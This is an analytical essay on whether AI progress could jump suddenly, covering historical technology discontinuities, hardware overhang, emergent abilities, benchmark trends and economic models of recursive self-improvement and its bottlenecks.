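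The missile had to pass an even sharper threshold, because an unpowered projectile can't cross the Atlantic unless it travels at about 7,000 knots. Anyone who followed the steady rise in rocket speeds could have predicted this jump.

Chemical explosives had improved about fourfold in a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons then released some 4,500 times as much energy as the same weight of TNT. That jump combined the recent discovery of fission with the Manhattan Project's spending of about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The jumps made by the Paris Gun and the *Great Eastern* probably happened because there had been little demand for anything like them. Few people before 1918 had any use for a shell that went 25 miles up, and the *Great Eastern*, about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, never filled its holds and lost money for years.

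Whether an invention counts as a jump also depends on what people measure. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same blast. Across the study, product features, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 discontinuities per trend, while all other measures had 0.7. A score on one AI benchmark is more like a product feature than a measure of AI's value to the people who use it, so jumps in benchmark scores are probably more common than jumps in that value.

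Two of the 38 trends came from AI, and neither jumped ten years ahead of its earlier course. The rating of the best chess program rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was a few years ahead of the trend, but that trend covered only two years.

### How often a technology jumps

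AI Impacts found a large and robust discontinuity in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent. It treats this as a loose upper bound because it picked trends that people already suspected of jumping. For a fairer sample, *A prior for technological discontinuities* uses 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that was not compiled with jumps in mind. It counts 12 with a big discontinuity, judging mostly from Wikipedia entries, and guesses that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter checks, which leaves 4 in 50, or 8 per cent. It then raises the figure for AI to about 30 per cent, partly because of GPT-3, and admits that it has no principled method for doing so. Commenters replied that GPT-3 had followed the existing trends in loss and spending.

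In both studies, the chance of a century-sized jump in any one trend is roughly 0.1 per cent per year. A trend picked in advance would then have about a 2 per cent chance of such a jump in twenty years. But one commenter pointed out that a jump in any strategically important skill would matter, whether or not anyone had picked it. With thirty independent trends, the chance of at least one jump in twenty years is about 45 per cent. AI skills tend to improve together, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 2 per cent.

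Another commenter thought the exercise missed the point, and asked whether progress in large ships had seemed continuous to Tokugawa Japan. The objection is fair, because steady progress can still seem sudden to people who aren't following the measurements or don't understand them.

### Arguments for a jump near human-level AI

The historical base rate of sudden jumps would be misleading if AI were especially prone to them. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers eleven arguments that it is. It finds none of them convincing but calls the question open.

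One argument for sudden jumps compares people with other apes, their close relatives. If the main difference between them is brain size, a fairly small increase in size seems to have made an enormous difference to what people can do, and more hardware might do the same for a machine. AI Impacts replies that evolution did not favour apes that were good at physics or engineering, so easy gains in those skills could have remained available for a long time, whereas AI developers aim at such skills directly. People may also owe much of their success to language, which lets one person's discovery spread to everyone.

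AI Impacts adds that if more hardware brought outsized gains, developers would be using enormous amounts of it well before they reached human level. Developers now use that much, and their models' prediction error has kept falling along a smooth curve. A change in kind is still possible at larger scales, but the comparison with apes gives little reason to expect one at any particular size.

Machines might become intelligent soon after someone finds a single simple insight that researchers are missing. AI Impacts responds that people have had many simple and valuable ideas, and few of them produced a jump. If researchers already have the insight, they still need to gather enough hardware, which usually happens gradually. The transformer is the closest recent AI has come to such an insight. Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage over the older LSTM grows with scale, so much of its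 benefit came through years of larger training runs.

Other arguments for sudden jumps rely on thresholds. For example, boats can improve steadily for centuries until one can suddenly reach the next island. AI Impacts responds with an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets pass 500 metres a second. Gunmakers would spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the gun's price would rise with its usefulness and its value for money wouldn't jump. This reply works only if the gunmakers know where the threshold is, and AI developers often don't know where theirs are.

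The argument that uneven skills cause sudden jumps is harder to dismiss. By the time a self-driving car is safe enough for every road, it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so cycling could become much safer as soon as such cars spread. AI Impacts replies that machines usually take over work one piece at a time, as satellite navigation did with route-finding. But some skills can't be handed over separately, and AI Impacts concedes that a driver can use a computer's map but not its reaction time.

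### How an overhang could release a jump

Hardware overhang is the argument that depends most directly on compute. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a situation in which there is enough idle hardware to run many powerful AI systems as soon as somebody writes the software. Not all researchers use the term this way, and *Taboo "compute overhang"* suggests that it should refer to how quickly developers could scale up the largest training runs.

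Suppose the world has a million suitable chips, but the best AI method gains nothing from using more than a thousand of them. Factories keep adding to the stock because people want the chips for video games, but AI capability stays where it is because the method limits it. Then somebody finds a method that keeps improving all the way up to a million chips. Developers rent or buy chips that already exist, and within months they are training with a thousand times as many as before. Capability jumps to the level a million chips allow. After that, it can grow only as fast as the chip supply grows or the methods improve.

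The size of this jump depends on how many chips were idle. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, so a thousandfold increase equals five years of ordinary growth. If developers were already using 100,000 of the million chips, the new method could use only ten times as many, which equals about twenty months of growth. If they were already using all of them, the new method would have no extra chips to use.

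A new method could still cause a jump if it was efficient enough to raise effective compute a hundredfold at once, so heavy use of hardware weakens the case for a jump but doesn't rule one out. But most improvements in methods are small, so somebody will usually have released a slightly worse system on the same chips a little earlier.

Chess had an overhang that nobody noticed at the time. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke found that Stockfish, a modern chess program, can run on an ordinary PC from 1994 and play at the level of Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. So ordinary PCs were powerful enough three years before that match, but nobody knew how to program them to play that well. Yet the ratings of chess programs rose smoothly, because programmers found the better methods a few at a time.

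A much larger overhang existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for games, and could easily switch to making chips for AI. The world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, an average of nearly fivefold a year for more than four years. This overhang therefore produced very fast growth but no single jump.

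Idle hardware is now scarce. Second Thoughts reports that demand for AI has exceeded supply, that rents for four-year-old chips have risen sharply, and that one analyst expects AI to take most of the world's memory-chip production in 2026. A developer also can't easily create a thousandfold jump in compute by spending more. The second phase of Colossus, a data centre built by Elon Musk's company xAI, needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a thousand times the compute would cost at least a thousand times as much, or $10 trillion.

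AI Impacts raises another way a sudden jump could happen, which depends on how much hardware the first human-level software needs. If the software runs on a few chips, the owner of a large data centre could run many copies immediately. If it needs an entire data centre to match one office worker, nobody will be able to run a million copies the next day. The present shortage of chips doesn't settle which will happen, because the shortage comes from today's software.

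A ban on training AI might also create an overhang, if chips kept improving in the meantime. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports a search through several hundred graphs for a technology that stopped for outside reasons and then caught up. The closest match was the land speed record. The war stopped progress in 1939, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, and in 1963 a jet-powered car began two years of very fast gains. Few people had much money or reason to break the record, so a usable engine could go unused for years, whereas AI has plenty of both money and interest. A ban would also shrink the market for AI chips, which would probably slow their improvement while it lasted.

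Some people have cited the risk of an overhang as a reason to develop AI quickly, before too many chips pile up. The If Anyone Builds It web page *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* calls this an excuse when it comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who then rushed to build far more hardware.

### Emergent abilities

Even without idle chips or a new method, models might gain abilities suddenly as developers make them larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. The paper plots test scores against training compute for several families of models. Many of the curves stay near chance over a wide range of compute, then rise sharply.

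On a test of short sums and multiplications, GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then did much better at about 2 × 10^22 operations. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did far better. The Word in Context test requires a model to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla failed it at every size. GPT-3's developers suspected that a flaw in its design caused the failure, but Google's PaLM, which has the same general design, passed with about five times Chinchilla's compute.

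The scale at which an ability appears can change. In one experiment, training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only much larger ones. Other researchers soon produced the same benefit in smaller models of a different type.

These jumps occur between model scales, so they needn't be sudden in time. PaLM's score on Word in Context rose between the version with 62 billion parameters and the one with 540 billion, which took about ten times as much compute to train. At fourfold growth a year, the field needs about twenty months to increase compute tenfold. If Google had trained more sizes in between, the ability might have appeared gradually.

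### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring rule can create the jump. As *Agentic Large Language Models* summarizes their argument, accuracy and exact-match scores give no credit for a near miss, so they can stay at zero for a long time and then shoot up, while the probability the model gives each correct token rises smoothly and predictably.

Suppose a model attempts a task with 20 independent steps, has the same chance p of getting each step right, and can't go back to fix a mistake. Its chance of getting the whole task right is p^20.

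| Accuracy on each step | Average steps right out of 20 | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14 | 0.08% |
| 80% | 16 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

A model that was already fairly good at each step of a task can get a bit better and, as a result, go from hardly ever producing a perfect answer to usually producing one. Given the same answers, a marker who gives credit for each step would see a small improvement, while one who accepts only perfect answers would see a large jump.

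Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six of their tasks, the models' loss improved well before their scores did. But they called the scoring rule an incomplete explanation at best, because some abilities also appear abruptly on multiple-choice tests, which have no long answer that one mistake could spoil. They also couldn't tell from the smooth loss curves at what size the scores would start to rise.

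*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tests Schaeffer's explanation on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. The researchers replaced right-or-wrong marks with two finer measures: the probability that a model gives to the correct choice, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the correct answer. Accuracy and both finer measures stayed flat until the model's loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. If right-or-wrong marking had created the jump, the finer measures should have removed it. The jump on these exams therefore seems to be more than an effect of marking, although the loss falls smoothly both before and after it reaches that level.

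A model's structure can impose a threshold too. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. Its author considers this a very strong counterargument to Schaeffer. The result proves that some thresholds are real, but it comes from a task built for the purpose, so it is weak evidence of how many useful abilities work this way. A model that writes out its reasoning can also spread a long calculation over many tokens instead of doing it all in one pass through its layers.

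More recent work mostly divides the question into parts. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) mentions the view that many supposedly emergent abilities come from training to follow instructions and from predictable improvement in using the examples in a prompt. It also notes that some researchers call an ability emergent because nobody trained the model for it, whether or not it appeared suddenly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) rejects the views that all emergence is an illusion and that none of it is. On this account, whether a jump is real depends on the task and on how the model learns it. That seems right, but it gives forecasters no general rule for predicting whether the next ability will appear suddenly.

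### When only a perfect answer is useful

Another reply to Schaeffer is that many real uses are all or nothing. A payroll program that gets four digits out of five right may pay an employee £92,500 instead of £12,500, and a computer program with one bad line may not run. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability is still emergent if it looks sudden under pass-or-fail marking but gradual under a finer measure. The finer measure is better for forecasting because it gives warning, but the sudden change matters more to an employer deciding whether to hand over the payroll.

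How suddenly a model improves at a long task depends on how fast its errors fall. If its error rate on each step halves every year, from 10 per cent to 5, 2.5 and 1.25, its success rate on a 20-step task rises from 12 per cent to 36, 60 and 78. The model goes from nearly useless to useful in three years, though its error rate falls at a steady pace.

### Google DeepMind's assumption of continuity

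Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities won't make large discontinuous jumps as long as inputs such as compute and research effort increase fairly gradually. This assumption lets Google DeepMind test its safety methods on each generation of models and prepare for what the next few increases in scale might bring, without having to handle an arbitrarily powerful system from the start.

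Shah and colleagues put no limit on how fast AI can progress in calendar time, because they think AI may speed up its own development. Their definition can therefore give a different result from AI Impacts'. Suppose AI-assisted researchers do ten years' worth of work in one year and capability rises in proportion. Shah and colleagues could call this continuous, since each unit of input brought the usual gain. But on a graph against time, capability would end the year nine years ahead of the old trend.

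The assumption concerns general capability, so it allows for thresholds in particular skills. A model can go from failing most 20-step tasks to passing them while its overall capability stays on trend. The assumption would be in doubt if models crossed many thresholds at once, for instance because hundreds of jobs all depended on whether a model could notice its own mistakes. Testing every generation would catch this only if each generation were a small enough step from the last.

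Shah and colleagues support the assumption of continuity by observing that AI progress hasn't looked discontinuous enough to suggest a leap from today's chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete. This is true, but it rules out only an extreme case. They also acknowledge that such a leap would very likely bring some major problem they had failed to foresee. Their plan depends on continuity, which is a good reason to keep checking for it. Genewein and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, similarly suggest that the future may look more like a series of transformative changes than one large step when human-level AI arrives.

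### Three recent measures

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, much as Ho and colleagues did. Epoch reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Epoch's later estimate, with data up to September 2026, is 14. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, scored 167 thirteen months later, a rate of about 16 points a year. By AI Impacts' method, Astra came a few weeks ahead of the trend, which is within rounding error.

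The older rate must have been about 8 points a year. The index is now roughly two years ahead of where that rate would have put it, but the lead built up gradually, through a change in the growth rate. Grace found discontinuities in 14 of the 15 trends where growth changed sharply, so a smooth change like this one is a little unusual. The index is the best of the three measures for detecting a jump in general capability, but it is worse at detecting a jump in one skill because the other benchmarks dilute it.

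Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, look much more like a jump. People can solve all of its environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September.

AI Impacts' method has little data to use here, because the benchmark had no trend before March. If the rise from March to July, about 7 points a month, is taken as the old rate, Astra's further 32 points came roughly three months early. The score also has a floor at zero, so models could have improved for years while still scoring zero. ARC-AGI-3 shows that a gap between people and machines can close within months, but not whether the underlying ability jumped.

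The same model scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with a different harness, the software that passes a model its observations and manages what stays in its context. The lower score comes from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and the higher one from a harness with features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. Changing the harness raised the score by 37 points, so part of the difference between the March score and 99.9 per cent comes from the software rather than from an improvement in the model.

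METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. If a task consists of independent steps that must all succeed, a model with 90 per cent accuracy on each step has an even chance of finishing about 7 steps, one with 95 per cent about 14, and one with 99 per cent about 69. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon, so if errors halve at regular intervals, the horizon grows at a steady exponential rate, while a single all-or-nothing test would show a sudden rise.

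In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes and estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. Claude Opus 4.6, released six months after GPT-5, reached about 12 hours. That is 1.75 doublings, or one every three and a half months, which is close to the recent trend. Even the slower rate since 2019 would have reached 12 hours only about five months later. METR has since corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent, but that change is too small to hide a jump of several years.

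METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours. It considers values above that unreliable with its present tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. With too few long tasks, the estimate depends on a handful of successes and on how the fitted curve continues beyond them. A model with a true horizon of 20 hours could be hard to distinguish from one with a true horizon of 200. At the old doubling rate, growth from 20 to 200 hours would take nearly two years, so a jump of that size among the newest models could go unnoticed.

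## How AI that does AI research could speed progress, and what limits it

So far, people have done most of the research that makes AI more capable, with more staff and chips every year. If AI systems did that research themselves, each improvement could help produce the next. This process, called recursive self-improvement, is the main reason to expect that progress might speed up without more people or hardware.

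In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Good's premises establish only that the first machine could design a better one. Suppose it designs a machine 10 per cent better than itself, which designs one 5 per cent better than that, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine improves on the last, as Good expected, but none is more than about 21 per cent better than the first. An explosion requires the gains to stay large, or to arrive sooner each time.

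### Faster machines and smarter machines

The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). In a speed explosion, machines design faster machines, which finish the next round of design sooner. In an intelligence explosion, machines design more intelligent machines, which are better at design. Either could happen without the other. An average person who thought a thousand times faster would do a thousand years of thinking in a year, but might never have a good idea about chip design.

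The speed explosion has a simple arithmetic, which Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, credits to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose the speed of chips doubles every two years, and AI researchers who run on those chips take over the work of improving them. The first doubling takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

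2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4

If AI researchers ran on the chips they designed, each doubling of chip speed might take half as long as the one before. Starting with a doubling that takes two years, infinitely many would fit into four years. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion assumes that every step in making a faster chip speeds up along with the researchers' thinking. People would still have to build the factories, and past doublings have needed more and more people and money.

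### How strongly progress feeds on itself

Ord starts from an equation that economists often use for such loops:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is capability, t is time and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r says how much an increase in capability raises the rate of further progress. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate. If r is 0.5, doubling A raises the rate by only 41 per cent, and if r is 1.5, it raises the rate 2.8 times. Here is what happens when A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year:

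| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 1.99 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |

The first column is quadratic growth, A = (1 + t/2)², and the second is exponential, A = e^t. The third is A = 1/(1 − t/2)², which has no finite value at two years. With r at 1, every doubling takes 0.69 years. With r at 1.5, the first doubling takes 0.59 years and each later one takes 71 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take only two years in total.

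Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. The usual view is that the equation might describe events well for a while, but that some factor it leaves out will make it inaccurate before the point where it predicts infinite capability. The curve can still be useful if it holds while capability rises a thousandfold.

In this equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that this happens because the equation uses a power of A, and that other formulas can grow faster than exponentially without reaching infinity in a finite time. In his example, dA/dt = A log A, an A that starts at 2 reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. The percentage growth rate keeps rising, but the doubling times shrink too slowly to add up to a finite total, so A is finite on every future date. This formula could apply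 if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the population grew, because they could use one another's results.

If an AI company's capability measure grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially. If that pattern continued, progress would become very rapid, but the measure would never reach infinity.

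### The time it takes to go round the loop

Researchers have to train, test and deploy a model before it can help with its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. A formula with a smooth curve leaves it out by assuming that each tiny gain immediately helps with the next, and including it changes the results a great deal.

If r is 2 and A again starts at 1, A becomes infinite after one year in the smooth version. If the gains instead arrive only once a year, when a new model is ready, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806 after four years. That is extraordinarily fast, but A stays finite because each step adds a finite amount and only a finite number of steps fit into any period. Ord proves that the curve can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time, here one year, shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into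 that time. If it does, the gain from each generation can be small, as long as the total gain has no limit.

Solomonoff's series meets this condition because each generation takes half as long as the last. But if no new chip can reach the researchers in less than a month, the doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and then one month each. Growth becomes exponential, though still very fast, instead of reaching infinity at the end of the fourth year. At that point the chips are 64 times as fast as at the start, and a year later they are 4,096 times as fast as that.

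A round of improvement takes much longer in some parts of AI development than in others. According to Ord, replacing the lithography machines that print chips takes decades and improving pretraining takes months, while a system can revise its own scaffold, the software around the model, in seconds. But repeatedly rewriting the scaffold around an unchanged model would probably soon stop helping. He therefore thinks that in a plausible explosion, growth would speed up as machines replace people in the development loop, settle into a faster exponential once the loop can't get any shorter, and level off as capability nears some limit.

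Even with these limits, the process could be fast and dangerous. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

### If the supply of chips stays the same

Chip factories take years to build, so a very fast loop would have to run mainly on existing hardware. It could still continue, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. If a new method halves the compute each one needs, the company can run twice as many.

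Two effects work against this. Researchers get in one another's way or duplicate work, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. Ideas also become harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. In the standard economic model, progress is proportional to labour raised to a power λ (lambda), which is 1 if no work is duplicated and lower otherwise. A second number, β (beta), measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With compute fixed and AI doing all the research, Ord's calculation gives r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential if r is above 1, which means λ is greater than β and the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems.

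That calculation covers only the thinking in research, but AI researchers also have to run experiments, which need chips too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent. If an idea takes a week to test on 1,000 chips, a million brilliant AI researchers sharing those chips can still test only one idea a week.

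How much this matters depends on whether labour and experimental compute are substitutes or complements. Butter and margarine are substitutes, because a baker who runs out of one can use more of the other. Bakers and ovens are complements, since a hundred bakers with one oven make little more bread than two. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). At zero, the inputs must grow together in fixed proportions, and the higher σ is, the more easily one can replace the other. A common formula for research output R, with labour L and experimental compute E given equal weight, is:

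R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The table shows what this formula gives if L rises a hundredfold while E stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 3.3 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2 | 30 times |

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) applies the same idea to tasks. In his model, growth in effective compute lets AI take over a growing share of tasks, including research tasks, while the tasks still left to people limit overall progress. His and similar models set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67. At those values, automating most of the work speeds up progress much less than the share automated suggests, until AI can do the rest as well.

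In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and experimental compute from AI companies' past behaviour. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can replace researchers with chips should shift its spending towards chips. In one version of their analysis, the two inputs were good substitutes. In another, which accounted for useful experiments getting bigger as the leading models do, they were complements needed in nearly fixed proportions. In the table, the first result corresponds to a thirtyfold gain and the second to no gain.

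Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could settle the question by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, though this would be expensive. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much faster their research would go with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

### The threshold for acceleration that sustains itself

AI can speed up research without starting an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

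(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

For the first, they note that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each been roughly tripling every year, which gives a return of 1. This means a company must double its research effort each time its algorithms become twice as efficient to keep improving them at the same percentage rate. The third comes from Epoch's Capabilities Index, on which doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The condition therefore holds if 4.5 extra points double the company's research effort, an increase of about 15 per cent per point.

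They found almost no direct evidence on the middle quantity, so they estimated it roughly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency would increase research effort by only 48 per cent, but the next doubling needs an increase of 100 per cent, so progress would slow without more people or chips.

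The fourfold figure is the staff's own assessment, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2 to 4 per cent per point over the same 16 points. Both figures concern people's work, but research output also depends on experiments.

But 9 per cent is an average, and the latest points may have raised productivity more than the early ones. Suppose productivity rose by half over the first eight points, then from 1.5 to 4 times its original level over the last eight. The gain over the last eight would be 13 per cent per point, close to the threshold. The threshold could also be lower. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that go up to tenfold a year, and using that figure instead of threefold in their formula would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below their own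 estimate. The calculation helps show what needs measuring, but its answer of "not yet" holds only by a small margin.

Gundlach and colleagues found that some better algorithms give their full benefit only in larger training runs. This is a reason to expect less progress from AI that does AI research if training compute doesn't grow.

Self-sustaining acceleration could also be temporary. AI may greatly improve one part of the training process but do little for another. If two necessary steps each take half the compute, cutting one to almost nothing can only halve the total. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Code that already reaches half of a chip's theoretical performance can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", and they expect faster gains on tasks whose answers a computer can check than on messier ones. AI could then become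 far better at speeding up training code without becoming much more useful to a hospital.

Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold in a different way. He divides the research gain that each improvement passes on to the next cycle by the rate at which further progress becomes harder. The result resembles the reproduction number of a disease, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. An improvement grows over successive cycles if the result is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

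Burtsev's model distinguishes a company's rate of progress from its reproduction number. A company with a reproduction number below 1 can still progress rapidly by spending heavily on chips and staff, and one with a number above 1 can show no unusual progress because the effect starts small. At a reproduction number of 1.5 and six months per cycle, an improvement's effect grows to at most 2.25 times its original size in a year, however much research the company does.

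Companies also learn from one another. Suppose two laboratories each have a number of 0.6 alone, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's advances. The combined number is 1.1, so acceleration could sustain itself across the industry even if no company could sustain it alone.

### Cheaper AI researchers and more capable ones

Many models of the loop treat enough weak researchers as equal to one strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

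He therefore separates efficiency, which is how much research work a chip does on the tasks AI can perform, from capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can perform at all. If the number of chips and people stays fixed, an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough.

If only efficiency improves, AI researchers cost almost nothing to run, but people still have to do the tasks AI cannot do. In Tadepalli's model, with his preferred elasticity of 0.61, unlimited AI labour on half the tasks raises research output by a factor of about six at most. The limit rises to a factor of about 370 if AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the company has to spread the same chips more thinly across them.

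To see which condition is harder to meet, Tadepalli compares the growth of efficiency and of capability with the growth of research labour. An explosion requires a ratio above 1. The compute needed for a fixed result falls at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year, while research labour grows at 0.86, so the ratio for efficiency is 1.07, just above the threshold. For capability he gets 3.45, well above it.

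The capability figure depends on a bold inference from METR's time horizons. Tadepalli takes the distribution of lengths among METR's 96 test tasks, assumes that AI research has a similar mix, and concludes that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work still left to people. Three doublings, which take about thirteen months at the rate he uses, would leave people less than 7 per cent of the work they had at the start. METR's tasks may be a poor guide to some parts of research, such as choosing which problem to study.

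When Tadepalli varied his inputs across their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49 per cent of cases. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect published estimates. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 per cent of cases, and knowing its true rate would remove nearly half of the uncertainty about the result. The model omits experimental compute, which makes an explosion look easier. Two other simplifications make it look harder. The model assumes that AI never takes over the last of the human tasks, and it counts an AI with better research judgement than any person only as a more efficient one.

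### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad questions the claim that self-improving AI will sustain explosive growth and quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad argues that predicting such unusual growth requires unusually strong evidence. He cites a 1960 paper that fitted a curve to the world's accelerating population growth and predicted an infinite population in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the world now has a little over eight billion people.

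Thorstad finds no such evidence in Chalmers, who argued that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's example was Alan Turing, who was not very different from an average person yet helped create the computer. Thorstad answers that this example describes a single moment early in the field, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer, so intelligence and design ability are not the same thing. Both points are sound, and Ord's mathematics supports the first, because whether a curve reaches infinity depends on its entire course, which can't be known from one stretch. But for the same reason, slow growth over one stretch can't rule out an explosion.

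Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity in the industry fell eighteenfold, and companies made up for it with huge increases in labour and capital. He adds that changing who does the research doesn't help, since the difficulty lies in the problems. That is true, but it leaves open how much research effort will be available. The chip industry had to recruit and train its extra researchers, while an AI company could make copies of its AI researchers. Ord, Cunningham and Tadepalli all include the growing difficulty of finding ideas in their models and examine whether the supply of researchers can grow fast enough to overcome it.

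Bottlenecks are a stronger objection. In Thorstad's example, if a tenth of the work can't be hurried, the gain is at most tenfold, and the same limit applies to millions of fast AI copies. He lists mining, factory construction and power generation among the steps that are hard to hurry, and there are physical limits to how small a transistor can be. These constraints count heavily against growth to infinity, and fairly heavily against growth by many orders of magnitude in a few months. They count much less against a tenfold acceleration, which his example allows.

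His last objection is that performance grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields, exponential growth in compute has produced roughly linear gains. If intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, he notes, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent since 1972. Ord would reply that whether a gain is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. The objection does refute the view that intelligence rises in proportion to transistor count, but it can't show that progress is slow in any sense that matters, because that depends on what a given gain lets an AI do.

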